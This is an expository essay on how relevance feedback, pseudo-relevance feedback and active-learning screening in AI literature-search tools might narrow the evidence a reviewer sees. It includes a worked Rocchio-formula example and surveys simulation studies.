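# Relevance feedback and the narrowing of evidence in AI-assisted literature review

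## How a search tool's feedback loop could narrow a literature review

In relevance feedback, an information retrieval technique, a searcher judges some of the results of a first search, and the system uses those judgements to change what it retrieves or ranks next. Stanford NLP's *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, a textbook chapter, explains that the technique is useful because people who do not know a collection find it hard to write a good query but can easily tell whether a document is the kind they want.

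Several tools for finding scientific papers use the papers a user saves to choose which ones to show next. Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's academic search engine, covers over 214 million papers. On its product page, *Our Product*, the institute advises users to save five relevant papers in a folder and mark three others as "not relevant". A recommendation feed then shows more papers like the five and fewer like the three. *WisPaper* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool built as a "closed knowledge loop". The tool builds an interest profile from the papers a user saves and uses it each day to cut the 50 to 100 new papers in a subject category down to three to five.

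A search tool that learns from the papers a researcher keeps might pick up the researcher's assumptions along with the topic. If the researcher keeps papers that fit their first idea of the question, the tool returns more papers that fit it and may never show a study that contradicts it. This is a guess about how several steps combine, and any of them might not happen.

### One review, from question to summary

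Suppose a researcher wants to know whether phones in the bedroom make teenagers sleep badly. She types "effect of bedtime phone use on adolescent sleep" into an AI literature tool. Her question is the seed, or starting point, of the search. A seed can also be a paper, a labelled example or a hypothesis. Her question carries a framing, meaning the assumptions and vocabulary built into it. It assumes that phone use affects sleep, though poor sleep could also lead teenagers to use their phones. It also uses "phone" and "bedtime" where another author might write "electronic media" and "pre-sleep arousal". Stanford NLP's *Relevance feedback and query expansion* (2008) illustrates this vocabulary problem with a search for "aircraft", which ought to match "plane" when it means an airplane but not when it means a woodworking tool.

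Conventional databases find papers by matching the words in a query, often joined by AND and OR. Many newer tools use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The tool computes an embedding of the question and returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to it. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes how commercial products mix these methods. In the Web of Science Research Assistant, a language model turns the question into a long AND/OR query for the ordinary database. Scopus AI runs a query of that kind alongside an embedding search and merges the results.

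Embeddings partly solve the vocabulary problem because they place "phone" and "smartphone" near each other, but a paper about how insomniac teenagers pass the night may still be some distance from both.

The reviewer sees a handful of the thousands of candidate papers because of the top-k cut-off, the rule that only the k highest-ranked results appear or go on to the next step. In the Web of Science assistant that Tay tested, k was 8. A paper ranked ninth there is in the database, but it will not be in her review unless she looks for it.

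A reviewer keeps four papers from a search tool's first list and presses "more like this". The tool uses those four as seeds for a second list (the classic formula moves the query toward the average of the kept papers). She keeps three more and asks for a summary of what she has saved. A claim in that summary that most studies find harm would cover only the seven papers she saved.

A search agent, a language model that writes its own queries, chooses what to open and gives an answer, would have done more of this for her. One of WisPaper's search modes does some of it. A model expands the user's question into several queries and writes a checklist that each paper must satisfy, and the user can edit both. One tool's output can also become another's input. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) introduces a system that ranks each day's new preprints for a reader, and proposes using the papers it picks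 to seed deeper searches by assistants such as PaperQA and OpenScholar, which write answers with citations. Any bias in the first tool's choices would then shape the second tool's starting point.

### What the researcher cannot see

Precision and recall measure how well she has done. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains that, for a ranked list, one computes both on the top k results. A paper is relevant if it bears on what she wants to know, whether or not it matches what she typed. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of a speech at whose "heart" was "an attack on the wine industry lobby". Its words closely match a query about wine and heart attacks, but it would not help anyone who wants to know about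 either.

Suppose forty relevant papers on phones and sleep exist. Thirty report that phones harm sleep, and ten report no harm or find that bad sleep comes first. A paper's stance is whether its findings support or contradict a given claim. For a reviewer whose hypothesis is that phones harm sleep, the ten papers are counter-evidence, the papers that contradict her hypothesis. The tool shows her twenty papers, twelve of them relevant, so precision is 60 per cent and recall is 30 per cent. If eleven of the twelve report harm, recall is about 37 per cent for the papers that support her hypothesis and 10 per cent for the counter-evidence. Overall precision and recall don't show this difference. She can check precision by reading her list, but to work out recall she would need to know how many relevant papers exist.

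She has produced a narrative review, in which the author decides what to look for and include while reading, and seldom records those decisions. In a systematic review, the authors fix the question, search and inclusion rules, and report them so that others can repeat the work. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reported search, although its authors present it as a conceptual framework, not a systematic review. They searched four databases and found 961 records, or 626 after removing duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 313, and screening full texts reduced them to 116. They also state that they searched for the phrase "filter bubble" and deliberately left out related terms such as "echo chamber". This choice of terms frames their search too, but readers can see it and, if they disagree with it, repeat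 the search with other words.

Those 626 records are a closed pool, a fixed set of already collected papers that someone then screens for relevance. Feedback is useful here because an active learning model re-ranks the unread papers after each human decision, so that the relevant ones tend to come up early. If the model ranks a relevant paper too low, a screener who reads to the end will still reach it, so the danger lies in the rule for when to stop reading. In an open search, each query determines which papers become visible at all, so a reviewer can read every result and still miss relevant papers.

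Real reviews mix open search with rating a closed pool of papers. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) describe doing both in their review of how food systems become sustainable. The team already believed that middle-level bodies such as regulators and professional unions mattered, and this belief guided the search. They picked some papers by hand from two theoretical traditions and put them into prompts as examples of what to find. After collecting about 180 papers, they asked ChatGPT for more and settled on 280. Two of the researchers then rated every paper in this closed pool. Lahlou and colleagues distinguish between wrongly rejecting a paper one has looked at and never having it in the set. They call the second mistake the "bias of ignorance" and find it especially worrying because it goes unnoticed.

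A good result for feedback in a closed pool does not carry over to open search, because in a closed pool the original database queries have already determined which papers can appear, and feedback only changes their order.

### Four links

The worry about the loop breaks into four claims, which researchers can test apart from one another.

1. The first query carries the searcher's framing.
2. The ranker returns what lies close to the query.
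3. The searcher keeps only what the tool has shown.
4. What the searcher kept steers the next round.

Researchers can test the query link by asking people with different beliefs to write queries on the same subject and comparing the queries. If most people write neutral ones, the loop has little to reinforce.

Ranking papers by closeness to the query may not narrow the evidence, because a ranker that scores topical similarity could well place opposing claims side by side. "Phones delay sleep in teenagers" and "phones do not delay sleep in teenagers" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a search for one could also bring up evidence for the other. A test would hold the query fixed and check whether papers of one stance rank above equally relevant papers of the other.

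Which papers a researcher keeps depends partly on what the search tool shows, since nobody can save a paper that never appeared. It also depends on the researcher's own choices, including whether they keep papers from both sides when the list has both. A study could test this without a search engine by giving people a balanced list and recording which papers they keep.

The steering link concerns what the tool does with the kept papers. One can test it by comparing searches that start from the same seed with feedback on and off. It isn't obvious which way the result should go. According to the Stanford textbook, relevance feedback can follow an information need that changes as the searcher reads. If our researcher saves a paper on insomniac teenagers because it interests her, the next list may lead her to a literature that her first question missed. Feedback can therefore help a searcher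 move beyond her original framing if she keeps papers that surprise her.

The query and ranking links alone can produce a lopsided first list, even in a tool with no feedback. Keeping and steering then determine whether later rounds correct the imbalance or make it worse.

### Three things that "narrowing" can mean

Studies measure narrowing in different ways. Some measure whether the reader sees papers covering fewer subjects, methods or fields. Others measure whether little-known papers drop out in favour of widely cited ones, or whether the reader sees fewer papers from the opposing side.

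A search tool could narrow a list by topic, by stance or by how well known the papers are, and a study of one kind of narrowing does not show whether the others occur. Our researcher's list could cover psychology, optics and paediatrics while every paper in it reported harm. It could also cover only a dispute between two laboratories over one experiment, and so be narrow in topic but evenly split in stance. Losing little-known papers would make the evidence more one-sided if those were the dissenting studies, but would change it little if the field's best-known paper were a refutation.

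Not all three kinds of narrowing are faults. A review of one question should drop unrelated topics, and a tool that kept suggesting papers on teenage diet would be a poor one. But losing the opposing side is a fault in any review meant to weigh evidence.

Stance is also the hardest of the three to measure. Software can estimate the spread of topics from the distances between embeddings, and citation counts can serve as a proxy for fame, but somebody has to judge what a paper found and about which claim. Some tools attempt a version of this. *KnowMe Paper Radar* mentions scite, which classifies citation statements as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited paper. Because stance is hard to measure, a paper that reports a loss of "diversity" has usually measured something other than the loss of counter-evidence, so readers have to check which measure it used.

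### The filter bubble, and narrowing without personalisation

Much of the public discussion of this subject goes back to the American activist Eli Pariser, who published a book about the filter bubble in 2011. In an interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. A favourite example, which he also gave on the radio in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, is about two acquaintances who each searched for "BP" during the oil spill. The search engine personalised their results, so one saw material about the spill and its environmental consequences, while the other saw stock tips.

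The filter bubble is a contested idea. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, argues that there is scant empirical evidence for it. Part of the problem is that the term has several meanings. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that some examined what the system recommended, some what users clicked or read, and some what users came to prefer. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022) proposes a stricter definition, quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), in which the diversity of a user's recommendations falls over time, "in any dimension of diversity", because of choices made on the recommending side. All three kinds of narrowing could fit that definition.

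Portenoy, Radensky and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to science in *Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles*. Search services learn from scientists' queries and clicks, the results influence what scientists search for next, and this cycle can amplify searchers' existing biases. They fear that scientists will retreat into narrower niches, that much-cited work will gain even more attention, and that fields will borrow less from each other. *Scholar Inbox* (2025) presents a personalised paper recommender and also lists the filter bubble effect as a known limitation of recommenders that work from a paper's content. These concerns are mostly about topics and fame, and hardly involve papers that disagree.

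For a literature review, the stress on personalisation is somewhat misleading. Leung and Urminsky (2025), who ran experiments on people searching, point out in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people can get one-sided results even when a search engine treats every user alike, because their search terms reflect what they already believe. Suppose our researcher's colleague suspects that sleeplessness comes first and types "do teenagers with insomnia use their phones more at night" into the same tool. Neither of them has an account and the tool has no information about either, yet they get different papers. Logging out or clearing the search history would not change this. If both then press "more like this", each gets a new list based on papers the other may not have seen.

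Several kinds of evidence bear on the four links. Mathematical analysis and simulated screening show what feedback does to a ranking under known conditions. Experiments show how people and search agents write queries and use the results. Audits test rankers and literature tools on selected queries. Reading and citation records show whether scientists' habits have changed as the tools have spread.

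## What the mathematics of relevance feedback predicts

Two of the four links, ranking and steering, are arithmetic, so anyone can work out by hand how they affect a small set of documents. Commercial tools mix several rankers and follow this arithmetic less closely, but it still shows which papers feedback pushes down a list and how much has to go wrong before a reader misses them.

### Cosine similarity and Rocchio's formula

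One can picture an embedding as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, and |q| is the length of the arrow q. Two texts whose arrows point the same way score 1, and two that have nothing in common score 0. Length cancels out, so long papers get no advantage.

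The classic way to use a searcher's judgements is J. J. Rocchio's formula, published in 1971 and made popular by SMART, the retrieval system of the computer scientist Gerard Salton:

new query = α × old query + β × (mean of papers marked relevant) − γ × (mean of papers marked irrelevant)

The means in Rocchio's formula come from working out the best query for a searcher who already knows every relevant and every irrelevant paper. The best query is the one that maximizes its average similarity to the relevant papers minus its average similarity to the irrelevant ones. If every paper's arrow has length 1, this difference is a constant times the cosine between the query and the mean of the relevant papers minus the mean of the irrelevant ones, so the best query points in the direction of that difference of means. Real searchers don't know all the relevant papers in advance, so Rocchio's formula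 uses the few papers they have marked and keeps part of the old query to limit how far the new one moves.

The weights α, β and γ set how far the query moves. According to the Stanford NLP textbook, reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15, though many systems accept only positive marks, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, still apply the formula to both keyword search and embeddings, with α = 1, β = 0.75 and no negative term.

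Feedback of this kind works well by the usual measures. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, tested 72 variants on six collections, the largest containing 12,684 documents. In each run they judged the top 15 results of a first search, built a new query from them and searched again. They removed those 15 documents before measuring the gain, because a document the user has already marked rises sharply in the second list but is of no further interest. In five of the collections, the best variant raised average precision by 47 to 160 per cent after a single round, and short queries gained most.

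Feedback usually finds relevant papers that the first query ranked too low, which counts against the idea that it only narrows the evidence. Salton and Buckley also suggested that it should work best in technical collections, where the relevant documents for a query may lie close together in the vector space. Feedback may miss a relevant paper that lies outside that area, and an average gain in precision can hide this.

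### A worked example with four papers

A simplified embedding with three coordinates can illustrate the case of the researcher with the question about bedtime phones. The first coordinate measures how much a text is about her topic, the second how much it uses her own vocabulary, A ("phone", "bedtime"), and the third how much it uses vocabulary B, from another field such as clinical insomnia research ("pre-sleep arousal"). Her query is (1, 0.2, 0), which is nearly all topic with a little of vocabulary A.

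The tool holds four papers:

- P1, at (0.96, 0.28, 0), reports that phones do not delay sleep. It refutes her hypothesis in her own vocabulary.
- P2, at (0.8, 0.6, 0), reports harm.
- P3, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), also reports harm, and leans harder on vocabulary A.
- P4, at (0.8, 0, 0.6), comes from the insomnia clinic and finds that the bad sleep came first.

All four arrows have length 1, and the query has length 1.02. P4's score is therefore 0.8 / 1.02, or 0.784. The order of the first list is P1, P2, P4, P3.

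She opens the top two, finds both relevant and presses "more like this". The mean of P1 and P2 is (0.88, 0.44, 0). Adding three quarters of that to the old query gives (1.66, 0.53, 0). P3 now scores 0.815 and P4 scores 0.762, which reverses their order. If she opens three papers in all, she reads P1, P2 and P3 and misses P4. Without the feedback, she would have read P4 as the third result in her first list.

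| Paper | First query | After marking P1 and P2 | After marking P1 and P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, refutation in vocabulary A | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| P2, reports harm | 0.902 | 0.945 | 0.887 |
| P3, reports harm | 0.745 | 0.815 | 0.728 |
| P4, contrary work in vocabulary B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.859 |

The swap does not depend on the exact weight. For a query (x, y, 0), P3 ranks above P4 whenever 0.6x + 0.8y is greater than 0.8x, or equivalently when y is more than a quarter of x. In the first query, y is a fifth of x. With P1 and P2 marked, any β above about 0.23 raises y above that threshold, and the usual value is 0.75. Marking P1 alone would have left the query at (1.72, 0.41, 0), slightly below the threshold, with P4 still ahead. Marking P2 as well causes the swap because P2 uses her vocabulary more heavily.

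In the reverse case she skims past P2, opens P4 and marks P1 and P4 as relevant. The query becomes (1.66, 0.305, 0.225), and its third coordinate is above zero for the first time. P4's score rises from 0.784 to 0.859, and the scores of other papers from the clinic rise too. One at (0.6, 0, 0.8), which uses vocabulary B heavily and shares no wording with her original question, rises from 0.588 to 0.691. The formula and weights are unchanged, but the search widens because she kept a different paper. She could keep P4 only because it ranked high enough on the first list for her to see it.

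### Same words and other words

The paper that directly contradicts the searcher ranks first in every column. The three coordinates don't record what a paper found, so feedback that moves the query toward a claim also moves it toward a denial in the same words. Similarity ranking therefore can't push dissenting papers down the ranking as long as they use the searcher's vocabulary.

P4 drops in the ranking because of its vocabulary, and it would drop just as far if it agreed with her. Feedback therefore skews the evidence towards one side only when stance and vocabulary are correlated. Suppose that 25 of 30 papers reporting harm use vocabulary A, but only 4 of 10 contrary papers do, because most of the doubters work in sleep clinics. A search that never leaves vocabulary A can reach 83 per cent of the supporting papers and 40 per cent of the contrary ones. If the same 29 papers using vocabulary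 A were split proportionally between the two sides, the search would still miss 11 papers, but its results would reflect the balance of the debate.

How often differences in stance match differences in vocabulary is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies. Rival laboratories that argue over one experiment share a vocabulary, but papers on a hypothesis that economists favour and anthropologists reject might well split along disciplinary wording. Real embeddings also have hundreds of coordinates or more, and some of those may partly encode stance, which the toy model leaves out. This is why audits that measure the recall of contradicting papers matter.

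Stanford NLP's *When does relevance feedback work* explains that Rocchio's method treats the relevant documents as a single cluster, represented by its average, and works less well when they form several clusters. This can happen when different groups of authors use different words for the same thing, as in Stanford NLP's example of Burma and Myanmar. The searcher also needs a first query that lands near the documents she wants, because feedback can extend a search from there but cannot start from a cluster she hasn't reached.

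Averaging causes problems even for a searcher who has found both clusters. The mean of ten papers in one vocabulary and one in another lies close to the ten, so a single dissenting paper has little effect on the search. If she keeps equal numbers from each cluster, the mean falls between them, where there may be few papers. A separate search for each cluster would work better.

### Pseudo-relevance feedback and query drift

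Searchers often don't mark any results as relevant. Pseudo-relevance feedback doesn't need them to. The system runs the query, assumes that the top k results are relevant, applies a formula such as Rocchio's and searches again. In the example, a system with k = 2 would assume that P1 and P2 are relevant, arrive at the query (1.66, 0.53, 0) and drop P4 to fourth place before the researcher had seen any results. With k = 3 it would include P4 in the average, and P4 would then score 0.825, ahead of P3 at 0.777.

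Cambridge University Press's *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), another page from the same textbook, reports that the technique mostly works but can cause query drift. If someone searches for copper mines and the top few documents all concern mines in Chile, the new query moves toward Chile. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) defines drift as the point where the expanded query no longer represents what the user meant, and attributes it to "noisy" documents among the top k. It proposes having a language model judge each top document and using only those judged relevant as feedback.

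That should help with Chile, but it would do nothing for P4. P1 and P2 are both relevant, so a careful judge would pass both, and the query would still drift toward vocabulary A. Filtering out noise protects the searcher's intent as she expressed it, but here her wording is itself in question. She might even trust the filter more than she should, because every document that moved the query was relevant.

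According to *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Albishre, 2026), researchers have done little direct testing of the assumption that the highest-ranked documents make the best feedback. They have studied when to skip feedback and how to filter it, but systems that use feedback usually just take the top k documents.

Systems that use embeddings simply combine the vectors of the top documents with the query's own vector, as *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025) describes. Newer systems can also generate feedback without using the collection. In HyDE, a language model writes several made-up passages that answer the question, and the system uses those as the feedback documents. Jedidi and Lin compared five feedback methods, including HyDE, on 13 test collections, among them biomedical search and the checking of scientific claims. Feedback from generated text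 alone was the most cost-effective. Feedback from real documents helped most when a strong first search had supplied them.

In a literature review, made-up passages change where the framing comes from. Asked how bedtime phone use affects adolescent sleep, a model will probably write a paragraph in which phones delay sleep, using the most common terms in its training data. This moves the query toward the majority's vocabulary before the system retrieves any papers. If the majority uses different words from the searcher, the shift could help her find papers that her own phrasing would miss, but it seems unlikely to lead her to a minority that uses its own terms. Jedidi and Lin measured how well relevant documents ranked, which leaves open whether the method finds such minority work.

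### Conditions under which the loop narrows

P4 loses only one place in this collection of four papers, but the loss can be much larger in a real collection. If two hundred papers were at P3's position instead of one, all reporting harm in vocabulary A, P4 would fall from third on the first list to 203rd on the second, although its score would drop by only 0.02. A small turn of the query can move many clustered papers past an isolated one.

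This harms the researcher only if she stops reading somewhere above it. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a fully greedy screening method. It starts from one relevant document, always gives the reviewer the highest-scoring unread documents, retrains on the answers and enlarges the batch by about a tenth each round. Cormack and Grossman built it for lawyers and medical reviewers who need virtually every relevant document, and it suits them because the reviewer continues until enough relevant documents have turned up. Greedy selection is harmful when combined with a small k or an early stop.

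People are poor judges of when to stop searching. Cormack and Grossman describe an older experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a document collection for 51 requests, continuing until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, when they had found only about 20 per cent. Roughly 80 per cent of what they retrieved was relevant, so their results looked good. They wrote their own AND/OR queries and used no feedback, so this mistake can happen without a feedback loop. A loop that keeps returning relevant papers that use familiar words would give a searcher the same false confidence.

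The absence of negative examples matters more than the small default value of γ suggests. Under the query (1.66, 0.53, 0), P4 had fallen behind P3. If the researcher also marks as irrelevant a paper at (0, 1, 0), which uses her vocabulary for an unrelated subject, perhaps the design of phone screens, then with γ = 0.15 the query becomes (1.66, 0.38, 0). P4 now scores 0.780 and P3 scores 0.763, so the contrary paper is back in third place. This happens because the negative mark reduces the weight on her vocabulary, which the irrelevant paper shares without sharing her topic.

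A badly chosen negative can do harm too. If she marks an off-topic paper from the clinic as irrelevant, an embedding system will move her query away from both vocabulary B and P4. Still, the little evidence available favours using negatives. Salton and Buckley found that Rocchio's formula did better with β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25 than with positive marks only. For recommender systems, *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) reports earlier work in which positive feedback reduced the variety of what users saw and negative feedback counteracted the effect.

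Cormack and Grossman's method gets negative examples without human labeling. In every round it draws 100 random documents from the collection, temporarily labels them "not relevant", trains on them and then discards the labels. In most collections nearly all of these documents will be irrelevant, so the labels are mostly correct and the classifier learns what irrelevant documents look like. The random documents help the classifier separate the topic from the rest of the collection, but the reviewer never reads them. A paper such as P4 reaches the reviewer only if the system fills a few places on the list by some criterion other than the highest score, as in diversified ranking.

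### What models of recommender systems add

The worked example covers one or two rounds, but theorists of recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs and products, have studied what happens over thousands. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a single user with a numerical level of interest in each item. At every step the system shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and being shown the items changes the user's interests. They call the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began.

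The simplest version of their model fits on a line. If μ is the user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing, then

next μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

where k and b are constants. When k is positive, each showing amplifies whatever interest or distaste is already there, and μ grows exponentially. When k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k and nothing degenerates. Jiang and colleagues extend this to random changes. Their first theorem covers an item that the system shows without end. Suppose that at any level of interest above some threshold there is a chance of a rise, and at any level below it a chance of a fall. Then interest will at some time exceed any bound one cares to name. If the steps are limited in size and the pull away from the centre never fades, interest runs off in one direction for good.

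They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. With four of them, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly shrank to the same five items. The fifth picked items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly. Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly degenerated faster than those that had to learn them. A little random noise made an exact recommender degenerate even faster, because it turned up items with a stronger pull, and only larger amounts slowed it down. The most effective remedies were continual random exploration and adding new items to the pool so that it grows at a steady rate or faster.

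How much of this applies to literature search depends on what corresponds to the user's interest. Jiang and colleagues model changes in the user, whereas Rocchio's formula changes the query, and the researcher may remain as open-minded as she was on the first day. Unlimited growth in the query's length would also have no effect on the ranking, because cosine similarity ignores length. If she marks P1, P2 and P3 as relevant and repeats the feedback indefinitely, the query's direction approaches that of their average, and P4's score falls toward 0.652 but not below it. That is enough to lose P4 in a crowded collection, but it is less severe than the outcome in the theorem.

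The theorem also requires the system to show an item infinitely often, which can't happen with a single paper. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, which brings the model closer to a daily feed that shows one school of thought for years. The model fits a review finished in an afternoon much less well. The sign of k is also an open question for scientific reading. A sixth paper with the same finding may strengthen a reader's conviction, or it may bore her and send her looking for something else, in which case k is negative and the degeneration never starts.

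Their conclusion about accuracy probably does transfer, since it depends mainly on greedy selection. A tool that models a researcher's taste more exactly will fill her list with closer matches and leave out the unusual papers that a cruder tool would occasionally include.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users with fixed preferences, so any narrowing comes from the system. Each user gets a set amount of value from each item and can judge most of it in advance. The user picks one item per round, favouring those near the top of the list, and never picks the same item twice, much as researchers read papers. The recommender learns from these picks, which its own earlier lists have shaped.

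The simulation compared systems trained once with systems retrained after every round. After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that served them best. With retraining in every round, all the systems except a random one made users' choices more alike than was good for them. This effect grew with the number of rounds and brought no matching gain in value. Users whose choices converged most with their nearest neighbour's tended to gain least.

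Chaney and colleagues measured how similar users became to one another, which in science would mean many researchers reading the same papers. Methods that rely on what other people chose homogenised the whole population most. Recommending by content, which is closest to what Rocchio's formula does with a researcher's saved papers, homogenised it least, though still more than was ideal. Citation counts and "others also read" features therefore seem more likely than "more like this" to make reading lists uniform.

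The simulation by Chaney and colleagues probably understates the problem for literature reviews, because it assumes that an item is worth the same whatever else the user has consumed. They say that a set of similar items is probably less useful than a varied one, and that a model that allowed for this would likely show larger effects. This clearly applies to evidence, since our researcher learns far less from a tenth paper reporting harm than from the first to report the opposite.

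Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether recommenders reduce the variety of what users consume, and Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. Their simulations used Amazon purchase records and Last.fm music-listening records, and varied the share of choices that users made from the recommender's list. At the end of a run, users who relied more on the recommender could appear to have more varied consumption. But when that share was held constant, each user's variety fell over time, under every recommender and in both datasets. Comparing users at one point in time can therefore give the opposite result from following them through the same simulation.

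Yet the share of choices the recommender made mainly affected how varied users were at the start and had little effect on the course of the decline, so it is hard to attribute the decline to the recommender. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 80 per cent of the items they considered were ones already popular with everybody or ones they had often consumed before, so their own choices also created a feedback loop. Repeat consumption is common with songs and groceries but rare with papers. Researchers do, however, habitually return to the same authors, journals and search terms, which would narrow their reading even without relevance feedback.

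## Simulated screening of a fixed set of papers

Real papers use less tidy vocabularies than the four in the worked example. Researchers can test feedback on them by replaying a finished systematic review on a computer. They take a closed pool of papers in which a human team has already marked the relevant ones, and count how many records a screener would have to read before reaching each relevant paper. This count shows how far down the list feedback leaves an outlying paper, and so how easily a reader who stops early would miss it.

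### Replaying a finished review

Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, describe the cycle that active-learning tools repeat:

1. The screener labels at least one relevant and one irrelevant record, usually a title and an abstract. These labels are the first training set.
2. A feature extractor turns the text of every record into numbers.
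3. The tool trains a classifier on the labelled records, and the classifier gives every unread record a relevance score.
4. The screener reads the highest-scoring record and labels it.
5. The tool adds the new label to the training set, retrains the classifier and ranks the unread records again.

Steps 3 to 5 then repeat until the screener stops. This is relevance feedback with a classifier in place of Rocchio's formula.

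In a simulation, a program takes the screener's place and labels each record that comes up with the original team's decision. It can run to the end of the pool and note when each relevant paper appeared. A paper's time to discovery is the number of records a screener must read to reach it.

Ranking saves a lot of reading on average. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, reports that finding 95 per cent of the relevant papers in recent benchmark tests took less reading with ranking than in random order, with savings of about 49 to 87 per cent of the pool. The savings are large because relevant papers are rare. According to *Autodiscover* (2026), the median share of relevant records in SYNERGY, a public collection of finished reviews with their screening decisions, is 1.9 per cent. Average savings don't show which papers come up last, or whether those papers have anything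 in common.

### Recall for each facet

Overall recall can hide the loss of a whole category. If 80 of 100 relevant papers are surveys and 20 are clinical studies, a screener who finds all the surveys and none of the clinical studies still has a recall of 80 per cent. In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) tested whether their greedy screening method, continuous active learning, leaves gaps like this. They simulated it on topics with several facets (sub-categories of relevant material) and measured recall for each facet and overall. The method efficiently reached high recall on every facet, and they concluded that it does not achieve its overall recall by leaving out identifiable categories.

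A likely reason is that the main category runs out. Once the reviewer has read nearly all the surveys, the highest-scoring unread documents must come from other categories. When she marks the first clinical study as relevant, the scores of other clinical studies rise, as happened in the worked example when the researcher marked P4. This happens only if she is still reading when the surveys run out.

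Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, ran an independent check, also for lawyers. The relevant documents were 1,676 short messages expressing prejudice, mixed with 2,000 others. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the relevant messages into 100 topics, the rarest with about four messages. Roitblat simulated continuous active learning in batches of 100 until recall reached 81 per cent. The messages found covered all 100 topics. A classifier trained on a random sample did equally well.

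These topics are clusters of vocabulary, much like vocabularies A and B in the worked example, so the result counts against the idea that feedback shuts out whole vocabularies. But the test was easy to pass. A random draw of 81 per cent of the messages would miss all four messages on the rarest topic only about once in 800 tries, so only a loop with a strong bias against some topic would have been likely to fail.

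Roitblat also offers a formula for the chance that the missed documents hold something new. If a search has found n₁ relevant documents, the most common topic that could still plausibly be absent from them has a share p, where

(1 − p)^n₁ = 0.05

If p is the chance that any one document contains this topic, the chance that the topic appears among the n₂ documents the search missed is 1 − (1 − p)^n₂. With 100,000 documents found and 25,000 missed, p is about 0.003 per cent and the chance that the topic appears among the missed documents is about 53 per cent. Multiplying this by the 5 per cent chance that the topic is absent from the found documents gives a 2.6 per cent chance that it appears only in the missed ones. Roitblat concludes that further searching is seldom worth the cost.

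The same calculation for 40 papers found and 10 missed also gives 2.6 per cent, because only their ratio matters, though p is now about 7 per cent. A lawsuit's search could miss only a very minor topic, whereas a literature review could miss a whole school of thought with three or four papers. Roitblat also counts a topic as found once one example turns up. That may be enough for a lawyer who needs a fact, but a reviewer weighing evidence also needs each side represented in proportion.

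### The seed and the representation of the text

The seed is the most obvious way for a searcher's framing to enter a screening loop. Critics of such tools in legal work had argued that a seed set chosen with keywords would bias the review unless it represented the whole collection. In their work on the fully greedy method, Cormack and Grossman cut the seed to one relevant document so they could test the effect of changing it. They tried a random relevant document, the top relevant result of a keyword search, and a synthetic document made from the topic description. They could imagine the keyword seed leading to a "myopic review".

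The method of choosing the seed document made little systematic difference to how many documents had to be reviewed. On one legal topic, reaching 75 per cent recall took 2,400 documents with the keyword seed, 2,200 with the synthetic seed and 2,400 with the random seed. Across 103 subjects in a Reuters news collection, the averages for the three methods were indistinguishable. Chance differences between runs, which came partly from the particular seed document, were much larger than any systematic difference between the methods.

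On a few topics the method found almost nothing beyond the seed. Cormack and Grossman point out that a user would notice this at once and start again with another seed.

Byrne and colleagues looked at individual papers. Their pool came from a review of software fault prediction and held 5,920 records, of which 48 were relevant (about 0.8 per cent, though the article prints 8). They first kept the seed fixed and varied the model, using ten combinations of four classifiers and three feature extractors. The extractors were TF-IDF, which weights the words in a text by how rare they are in the collection, and Doc2Vec and SBERT, which produce embeddings. They then kept one model fixed and ran it 48 times, starting from a different relevant paper each time.

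The same paper was hardest to find in both experiments. Reaching it took an average of 1,682 records across the ten models (standard deviation 1,076) and 1,318 across the 48 seeds (standard deviation 20), so its position depended much more on the model than on the seed. The extractor made more difference than the classifier, mostly because Doc2Vec ranked papers differently from the other two extractors. The harder a paper was to find, the more its position varied between models.

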